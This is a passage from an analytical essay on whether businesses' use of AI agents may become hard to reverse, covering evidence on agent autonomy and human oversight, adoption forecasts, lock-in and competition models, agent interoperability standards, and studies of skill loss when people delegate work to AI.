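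Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on what people let agents do. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from software that its customers had connected to Claude, and used Claude to classify them. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

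That figure is low partly because nearly half the tool calls were in software engineering, where programmers store earlier versions of their code and can usually restore them. Irreversible actions might be far more common in customer service.

A long task can also have a high chance of including an irreversible action even when the rate per action is low. If such actions occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, a task of 50 tool calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that chance. The measure also covers only single actions, so it would not count a gradual loss like that of the travel company's booking department.

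Anthropic also acknowledges that it had data only on its own customers and couldn't always tell a real action from a test. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that some recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high.

People delegate more as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. This is some evidence against Gwern's prediction that people will check less as they trust more, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Less reassuringly,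 in customers' software a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex.

Most delegation is still brief and leaves the main choices to people. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. In separate research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Outside software, deep delegation seems rare. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey in which 6% of workers who used AI at small businesses said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

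People are giving agents larger tasks. During December 2025, 2.1% of personal Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours, according to Johnston and colleagues. During May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated the hours from the text of each request, so the figures describe what people asked for, whether or not the agent managed it.

AI developers also report that their own staff are delegating more work to agents. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic sells Claude Code and reported these figures about itself, as OpenAI did with its 99.8%, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. The number of interventions also doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the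 finished code.

### A forecast from two readings

It is tempting to turn the Census figures into a date. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest such curve is the logistic,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)),

where *p* is the share of firms using the technology, *t* is the time in years, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets the speed. Rearranging it gives

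ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*.

The left side is called the log-odds. It rises in a straight line, so two readings are enough to fix the curve.

The Census Bureau found that roughly 18% of American firms used AI in late November 2025 and roughly 22% in late July 2026. The log-odds of use therefore rose from ln(0.18/0.82) = −1.52 to ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27, an increase of 0.25 in eight months, or about 0.38 a year. If they kept rising at that rate, they would reach zero, the point at which half of firms use AI, after about 3.4 more years, by the end of 2029.

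Other pairs of readings from the same survey give very different dates.

| Readings | Rise in log-odds a year | Half of firms by |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 22%, eight months apart | 0.38 | December 2029 |
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) and 21.8% (26 July 2026) | 0.42 | August 2029 |
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) and 24.6% (4 October 2026) | 0.50 | December 2028 |
| 21.8% (26 July 2026) and 24.6% (4 October 2026) | 0.82 | February 2028 |
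| 18.9% (25 January 2026) and 19.5% (3 May 2026) | 0.14 | Early 2036 |

The readings vary by a point or more from one survey to the next, and small errors grow when the curve extends for years. Fitting the curve to all 24 readings from before the latest wording change would reduce this problem, but it would still assume that every firm will eventually use AI. A curve that levels off at 40% can pass through the same two readings and never reach half.

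Even a perfect forecast of this Census series would not show how widely agents will be used. Nearly every firm could use chatbots while few delegate anything, or agents could spread quickly within firms that already report using AI, which would leave the Census figure unchanged. Extrapolating from the recent growth of Codex doesn't work either. If the 17.3% share of business users grew fivefold every five months, as the total number of Codex users recently did, it would reach 87% by November 2026 and an impossible 432% the following April.

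Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans to use AI with their actual use six months later. In 2023 firms overestimated how much their use would grow. By late 2025 their forecasts were close, with just over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% using it by the second quarter of 2026. Firms seem to know what they will do in six months, but reorganising an industry would take much longer.

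### Fast invention, slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such reorganisation will take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, people deciding to use them, and that use spreading through the economy. A better model can appear within months, but a hospital that wants to use it must still test it on patients, settle who is liable for mistakes, train its staff and change its procedures. Further improvements to the model do little to speed up these steps. Where errors have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further.

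The slow spread of some earlier technologies gives them some support. Johnston and colleagues recount the economist Paul David's study of electricity in factories. Many owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came only after they replaced that motor with many small ones and rearranged the factory floor, and this took decades to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

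That average is a poor guide to agents because Comin and Hobijn measured the time until a country began to use a technology, and people in many countries already use agents. They also found that newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. David's case is a closer comparison because it concerns how long people took to organise work around a technology they already had.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, provides the best-known evidence of quicker uptake. Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a computer cost far more than a free chatbot account, and that most people used generative AI for only a small part of their working time. Bick and colleagues also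 found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, which is fast but not unprecedented. Both sides can accept all these numbers, but they disagree about whether to measure speed by how many people use a technology or by how much of their work it changes.

Johnston and colleagues argue that agents could break the historical pattern because trying a new way of working costs less than rebuilding a factory. Their best example is OpenAI. In departments that adopted Codex later, such as legal and recruiting, its share of tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. But OpenAI gave its staff training and unlimited use, and many of them help build the product. An ordinary law firm has none of these advantages, and its clients may object.

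The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from software, where agents have gone furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects, and released 30% more finished versions.

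Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero it can't replace it at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the standard formula at 0.25 is

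*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is the output of a stage, *A* is the code that reaches it and *H* is the human work. Starting with both inputs at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% if people do no more reviewing than before. This is close to Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, and he would expect firms to respond by automating the review as well. They may, but the data up to 2026 show that most of the extra code has not yet become finished software.

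Customers have not responded much to the extra software either. The number of new applications rose in most of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in the three months after release did not increase in any of them. The study relies mostly on public code, can't measure quality directly, and leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains might be larger.

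Executives report a similar gap between use and results. Most firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The survey mostly covers a time before capable agents, so it can't show that agents have no effect. Early electric factories would have reported little benefit too, so the results are consistent with either a delayed benefit or none at all.

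### The version of step 1 that the data support

The first step would fail if people tried agents but seldom went on to use them routinely, or if their use stayed confined to one or two trades. Trials have led to routine use in software, where many engineers use agents regularly. At OpenAI, agents have largely replaced chatbots. But agents could still end up being used mainly for programming. Other uses are growing faster, but from such a low level that they could stop well short of becoming common.

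The data therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the argument. Agents have quickly become routine in software development and are starting to spread into other office work, while most organisations outside software either don't use them or use them lightly. The Census Bureau could test the broader claim by asking firms whether they let software act on its own, how often, and whether a person approves those actions first.

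Even if agents spread slowly, their use becomes harder to reverse once firms reorganize around them. A factory that replaced its steam engine with a single electric motor could have gone back to steam fairly cheaply. Once the owner had rebuilt the floor around dozens of small motors, going back would have meant rebuilding it again. Most firms that use agents are still closer to the factory with one motor, so they could stop at a modest cost, but software companies are closer to the rebuilt factory.

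## Why use can sustain itself: increasing returns, competition and standards

How much a firm would lose by giving up agents depends partly on how many other firms use them. Each firm that adopts agents can make them more valuable to the next, take customers from firms that still rely on staff, and add to the software that works with any agent. These effects can keep a firm using agents even before it has reorganized its work around them.

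### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns if each adoption raises its value to later adopters. Arthur built his model of lock-in on this effect. He set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published its best-known form as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, firms choose between two new ways of doing a task. Here, one way relies on agents and the other on staff with better ordinary software. The firms choose one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each keeps what it picked. Half start out preferring one way and half the other. For example, each way might be worth 10 to the firms that prefer it and 6 to the others, plus 1 for every firm that has already chosen it.

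If *a* firms have chosen agents and *s* firms have chosen staff, a firm that prefers staff gets 10 + *s* from staff and 6 + *a* from agents. It will choose agents once

*a* − *s* > 4.

| Firms with agents | Firms with staff | Value of agents to a firm that prefers staff | Value of staff to it | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Staff |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 | Staff |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 12 | Either |
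| 7 | 2 | 13 | 12 | Agents |
| 14 | 2 | 20 | 12 | Agents |

Once agents lead by five, both kinds of firm choose them, so the lead can only grow. Before that point, each new firm is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. If indifferent firms follow their natural preference, it takes 25 firms on average for one side to get five ahead. Both sides start with an equal chance of doing so, but a side that is three ahead has an 80% chance. Two identical industries could end up with opposite arrangements because a few machines wore out in a different order.

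Delay also matters in the model because the subsidy needed to bring firms back to staff grows with agents' lead. When agents lead by five, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to bring back firms that prefer staff. When agents lead by 12, the subsidy must exceed 8 to bring back those firms and 16 to win over firms that prefer agents. Arthur concluded that modest taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in, while large ones can push the whole market the other way.

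The use of agents could produce increasing returns in several ways. Once one company has built a connection between agents and a hotel database, other companies' agents can use it too. Records of failed bookings can help developers improve the next model. A clerk who has learned to supervise agents can take that skill to a new employer. Websites may also adapt to agents. ITWeb's *Why your business should care about AI agents*, a promotional article, describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released in 2025 to let agents buy from online shops. Shopping agents become more useful as more shops support the protocol, and shops have more reason to support it when more shoppers use agents.

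These examples don't supply a figure to replace the 1 in the model, and the true figure may shrink as agents spread, because the ten-thousandth tool probably adds less than the tenth. Arthur found that if returns level off, the two technologies can share the market indefinitely. Returns can even be negative. For example, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites. Similarly, agents need computing power, and heavy demand can raise its price.

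Arthur's model also starts from a different situation, in which two technologies with no users compete to replace an obsolete one, whereas agents compete with staff who already do most of the work. If 1,000 firms relied on staff, none used agents, and each firm still added 1 to the value of its choice for other firms, no firm in the model would ever try an agent. Real firms did try them, because developers improved language models before many customers had adopted them, and because one more firm with booking clerks no longer makes clerks more valuable to other firms. The model therefore fits competition between two agent designs better than competition between agents and people.

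### Is lock-in usually a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects but doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad choice when a better one is within reach. They distinguish three situations. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second, it turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible option and still failed to take it. Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing example of one.

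Arthur used video recorders as an example of lock-in. Sony put its Betamax recorder on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. Despite Sony's early lead, buyers preferred VHS. It outsold Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

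Christopher Sholes arranged the letters of the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop the metal bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Arthur cited reports that typists were 35% faster on the Dvorak layout, invented in 1932. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute this example, arguing that the history does not support the claim that QWERTY is a costly mistake.

They expect such mistakes to be rare because someone who knows of a better option can profit from it. The owner of a superior technology can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money from later customers. Buyers can also look ahead or wait. If every adoption makes agents more valuable, a firm benefits from letting others adopt them first. Firms in Arthur's model cannot wait, because they must choose as soon as their equipment fails.

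This remedy works less well for getting firms to switch back from agents to people. AI companies own their products and can sell them cheaply at first, but nobody owns the practice of employing trained booking clerks, so nobody would profit from paying the first few firms to return to it. People harmed by agents' mistakes might gain from a switch back, but they are many and scattered, and each loses too little to organise one.

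A change can also be efficient by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard and still be hard to reverse, because they count staying as the right choice when going back costs more than it is worth. The travel company that kept its agents after ten years of delay would meet that standard. They also add up gains and losses across everyone, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. Their evidence comes from private markets, and in a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledged that less is known about lock-in elsewhere, which would include courts, schools and armies. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that firms will adopt agents by mistake, but a weak reason to expect that firms could easily stop using them.

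### Competition between firms

In a competitive market, a firm that keeps its staff may lose customers when others adopt agents, whereas in Arthur's model it is no worse off. An opinion article from NDTV Profit argues that this competition will make adoption hard to slow, since "a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does."

Suppose two travel companies each make a profit of €5 million a year with human staff. Using agents would save a company €2 million a year, but it would pay €1 million in refunds for the agents' mistakes. If only one company uses agents, its faster service also takes €2 million of profit from its rival. If both use them, neither gains customers from the other, and they compete on price until the €2 million each saves has gone to travellers. The table shows the first company's annual profit in millions of euros. The second company faces the same choice.

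| First company | Second company keeps staff | Second company uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps staff | 5 | 3 |
| Uses agents | 8 | 4 |

Each company earns more with agents, whether the other uses them (4 instead of 3) or not (8 instead of 5). Both therefore adopt agents and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 5 if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Observer, Mehdi Paryavi, head of the International Data Center Authority, gives a related warning that companies in the same sector will find the same best uses for agents and end up with nothing to set them apart.

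If only one company went back to using staff instead of agents, its profit would fall from 4 to 3, and it would also have to pay for recruitment. Both companies could gain if they went back together, but a competition authority might treat their agreement as a cartel, so a legislature would probably have to require the change.

It might have good reason not to, because travellers save €4 million in fares while the two companies together lose €2 million. The country as a whole is better off unless other losses, such as mistakes that aren't refunded and the hardship of clerks who can't find new work, come to more than €2 million.

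The pressure would also disappear if a court made each company refund €5 million instead of €1 million, because a company would then earn more with staff whatever its rival did. The same would happen if agents saved no money and attracted no customers. Findings by Yotzov and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues are some evidence that agents have so far saved little money and attracted few customers. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, published in July 2026, a consultant reports that companies are still building agents for single tasks such as collecting documents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, from October, likewise describes large companies as still experimenting.

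A firm that finds no gain from a small experiment loses little by stopping, and surveys can easily miss such firms. The share of American firms that use AI rose by 7.3 percentage points between November 2025 and October 2026. That could mean 7.3% of firms started and none stopped, or, say, 15% started and 7.7% stopped. Telling these cases apart would require surveying the same firms over time.

Fear of falling behind rivals could still drive adoption where gains are small. Paryavi cites a survey by Cloudera, a data software company, in which 96% of IT leaders planned to use agents more over the following year. That figure alone doesn't show how many had seen a benefit and how many were afraid of falling behind.

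### An experiment on social media

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether people can feel compelled to use a product they wish did not exist. They studied TikTok and Instagram, not AI agents. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 students at American colleges to put a price on giving up one of the platforms for four weeks, with real money at stake.

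The researchers first asked how much a student would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would need if the researchers had also offered to pay the other participants at the same university to leave. Finally, they asked whether the student would want all the participants to leave together, and how much that would be worth to the student.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
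|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others were also paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users worse off because the platform exists | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user valued the platform at $55 when the alternative was being the only one without it, but at minus $24 when the alternative was nobody having it. The $79 difference is the cost of being left out. Among users who wanted a world without their platform, the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out.

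The joint departure was partly hypothetical, because it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to leave, so students' doubts probably made the measured effect smaller.

Bursztyn and colleagues also ran the experiment with map and navigation apps, and found that users were glad those apps existed. A popular product that is hard to do without is a trap only if one person's use makes life worse for people who don't use it.

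Agents could resemble either case. When an agent rebooks one traveller's flight, other travellers are mostly unaffected, as with maps. When an agent sends out 500 job applications for one person, people who write their own applications become harder to notice and may feel forced to get an agent too. Firms differ from students because they lose profit rather than companionship, and their customers may benefit from the competition. Researchers could ask job seekers or managers the same three questions to find out which uses of agents are traps.

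### Common standards

If each of five models needed its own connection to each of 200 tools, developers would build 1,000 connections. With a common standard, they would build one for each model and one for each tool, or 205 in total. Agents now make most of these connections through two standards.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It standardizes how agents find out what a tool can do and send it requests. An airline can build one MCP server, a program that offers its flight search in this format, and any compatible agent can use it. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports more than 10,000 published servers, and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. There are far fewer users than downloads, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. But SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation*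 lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that support MCP, so MCP has no major rival.

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent pass tasks to another. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and where to reach it. A traveller's agent could read the card of a hotel's agent, ask that agent to hold a room until midnight, and receive updates until the hotel confirms. Neither agent has to reveal its memory or tools. IBM had a competing protocol but merged it into A2A by August 2025, as one would expect if each new user makes a standard more valuable.

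The same organisation now looks after both standards. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic contributed MCP to it (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) announced in August 2026 that A2A was joining MCP in the new foundation. The foundation's top-tier members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (DBTA, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*). This arrangement makes it harder for one supplier to shape a standard to its own advantage, but all five companies sell agents or the computing power behind them, so they share an interest in wider use.

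Early design choices in a standard become hard to change because many people build on them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains how developers can adapt to one such change. In older versions of A2A, a message about a task in progress gave the task's status as "working". In version 1.0 the status is "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and messages no longer carry a separate label for their type. A program written for the old format may not be able to read the new one. If the travel company updates its agent before some hotels update theirs, its agent must handle both formats for a while.

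That repair is small for each program, but everyone who uses the standard has to make it, and those who switch first gain little until others follow. Railways had the same problem with track widths, which the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* treats as a case of increasing returns. Software has an advantage over railways because a program can translate between two formats without any physical rebuilding.

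Some design choices, such as how permission passes along a chain of agents, matter more than the wording of a status message. Trent (2026) points out in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that developers have not settled this one. If a traveller's agent asks a booking agent to pay a hotel, the hotel's system needs to know who authorised the payment. If thousands of hotels built systems that recorded only the last agent in the chain, they might not be able to tell who had approved a disputed payment, and fixing this would mean changing every system.

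### Leaving a supplier and leaving agents

A common interface weakens one kind of lock-in. Say the travel company's agent uses 40 tools, and a separate connection to each costs €5,000. Without a standard, changing models could mean rewriting all 40 connections for €200,000. With MCP, the company keeps the connections and might spend €30,000 checking that the new model handles visa rules as well as the old one did.

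Some obstacles to changing supplier remain. The agent's memories may be stored only in the old supplier's format, and staff will be used to one product. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026) advises companies to keep their instructions and tool definitions in their own files for this reason. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is an example of such a change in a large organisation.

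None of this makes it cheaper to stop using agents for booking altogether. The company would still have to rebuild its human department, which would cost more if the remaining clerks had lost their skills. It would also lose the use of 40 working connections, and that loss adds to the forgone benefit in the test for reversal.

| | Leaving one supplier | Giving up agents for the task |
|---|---|---|
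| Tools that follow an open standard | Easier | Harder |
| Rivals that use agents | Little effect | Harder |
| Staff who know only one supplier's product | Harder | Little effect |
| Staff who no longer know the task | Little effect | Harder |

Firms can easily replace one model with another, which is a good reason to doubt that they will become captive to OpenAI or Anthropic. They could still become locked in to using agents in general, and easy switching may even contribute to this, because a company that can escape a price rise or a faulty model by changing supplier has one less reason to give the work back to people.

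## Dependence and the loss of skill

A firm depends on agents for a task if it could no longer do the task acceptably without them. A firm can use agents every day without depending on them. If the travel company's agents make all its bookings but its clerks could take over tomorrow and serve customers nearly as well, the company uses agents by choice. The direct test of dependence is to take the system away and measure what people can do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that records of AI use can't replace this test because they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do alone.

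The answer also depends on what level of service is required and how quickly it must be restored. A company that could restore normal service within a week is much less dependent than one that would need a year.

### Three ways to lose an ability

Suppose the company used to have 20 clerks who each made 20 bookings a day, or 400 in total. It could lose that capacity in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

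| What has happened since agents arrived | Bookings a day without agents | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 clerks stayed, but lack of practice has slowed each of them to 12 bookings | 240 | Practice |
| Ten clerks retired, and their successors have only ever supervised agents | 200 | Training from the beginning |
| Fifteen clerks left, and the company didn't replace them | 100 | Recruitment, then training |

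Most research covers skills that people have lost or never learned, because researchers can test individuals for these. Such tests can't detect the skill an organisation loses when 15 of its 20 clerks leave, since the five who remain would pass any test. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, acknowledges that it infers its conclusions about organisations from studies of individuals.

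### Learning a new skill with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. Each had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Sessions averaged about an hour, so the trial didn't measure what anyone remembered a week later.

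Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the other group took about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an agent's work.

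How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been better learners. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people who use agents don't have to think about what to ask.

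A larger set of trials tested what happens just after people lose access to AI. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning and gave the group three more problems. The other group worked without AI throughout.

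| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved: AI group | Final problems solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could stay in the AI group by copying answers. When the researchers instead selected people by a test taken before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In that experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints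 solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

These experiments took about 15 minutes, and participants were tested immediately after losing access to the AI. The group without AI had just practised on their own, so part of the gap reflects practice that the AI group missed. Participants also received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, so the results measure willingness to try as well as ability. The effect would still matter, because workers who never practise or who give up early will learn less. But a temporary drop after 15 minutes of using AI is weak evidence of what happens after five years.

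Studies with longer follow-ups disagree. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm after AI was removed and a modest benefit for less educated participants, but it too measured only short-run effects.

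Part of the disagreement may come from how much of the thinking the AI did. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, those who had practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. Students who used a version that gave hints showed no detectable loss. An agent is closer to ordinary GPT-4, which gives answers, because its purpose is to finish the job. Still, a firm could ask trainees to attempt a booking before they see the agent's solution.

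### Losing a skill that people already have

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The software was an image-recognition aid, not a language model. The study compared colonoscopies done without the aid in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, when the doctors were using it with other patients. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

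*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

A newer study from Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without the aid, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

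| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the periods before and after the aid. But their study could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a small improvement and a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be proportionally almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations after the aid was gone.

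Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days and may have looked less carefully without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up entirely. If so, the loss is temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their last set of examinations, on average, about four months after the set with the aid. A hospital that switched its aid off might then have some months of poorer detection, but would not have to retrain its doctors.

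### A model of collapse

None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether a loss of skill could become permanent. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, approach that question with a mathematical model. It has two quantities that change over time:

- *H*, human capability at a task, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence)
- *D*, the share of the work that people delegate to AI, from 0 to 1

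AI capability, *K*, stays fixed on the same scale as *H*. Human capability changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning. It is faster when people do more of the work themselves (1 − *D*), and it slows as they approach full competence (1 − *H*). It also depends on how much they already know (*H*), plus a small amount *ε* for what schools and training can teach people who know nothing. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. If everyone delegates at the average rate, delegation changes according to

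d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*].

People delegate more when AI is better than they are (*K* − *H*) and when others delegate (*δD*).

The table below applies these equations to two levels of AI capability. It uses Park and colleagues' baseline values (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03, *γ* = *δ* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.01) and their starting point, where people have 80% of full competence and delegate 10% of the work.

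| Time steps | *H* when *K* = 0.7 | *D* when *K* = 0.7 | *H* when *K* = 0.9 | *D* when *K* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.96 | Under 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

When *K* is 0.7, people start out better than the AI, and practice improves them further, so they delegate less and less. When *K* is 0.9, the AI starts out slightly better, so people delegate more, and seeing others delegate adds to the pressure. Their skill holds up for about ten steps because they still do most of the work. Then they forget faster than they learn, the gap between them and the AI widens, and delegation rises to nearly 100%. Park and colleagues call this reversal from a modest improvement in the AI the enrichment paradox, after a model in ecology in which more food for the prey destabilises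 a population of predators and prey.

Park and colleagues' full simulations follow 100 people, add random variation, and assume that AI can do about 70% of tasks. Average human capability ends above 0.80 if *K* is below 0.80, at 0.59 if *K* is 0.85, and at 0.16 if *K* is 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where the decline is steepest. The two equations alone have a lower threshold, and from this starting point they already lead to collapse when *K* is 0.80.

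Suppose that capability has fallen to zero and a government removes the AI, so *D* is 0. At first people learn at a rate of only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per step, about 1/25 of the rate at half competence. Solving the equation shows that they need about 92 steps to reach half competence, and more than half of those steps are needed to get from 0 to 0.1.

This slow start comes from the assumption that people learn in proportion to what they already know. If learning depended only on practice and the distance from full competence, recovery to the halfway point would take about 14 steps. If *ε* were zero, recovery would never begin. The possibility of permanent loss is therefore built into the learning term, and the value of *ε* determines how close the model comes to it.

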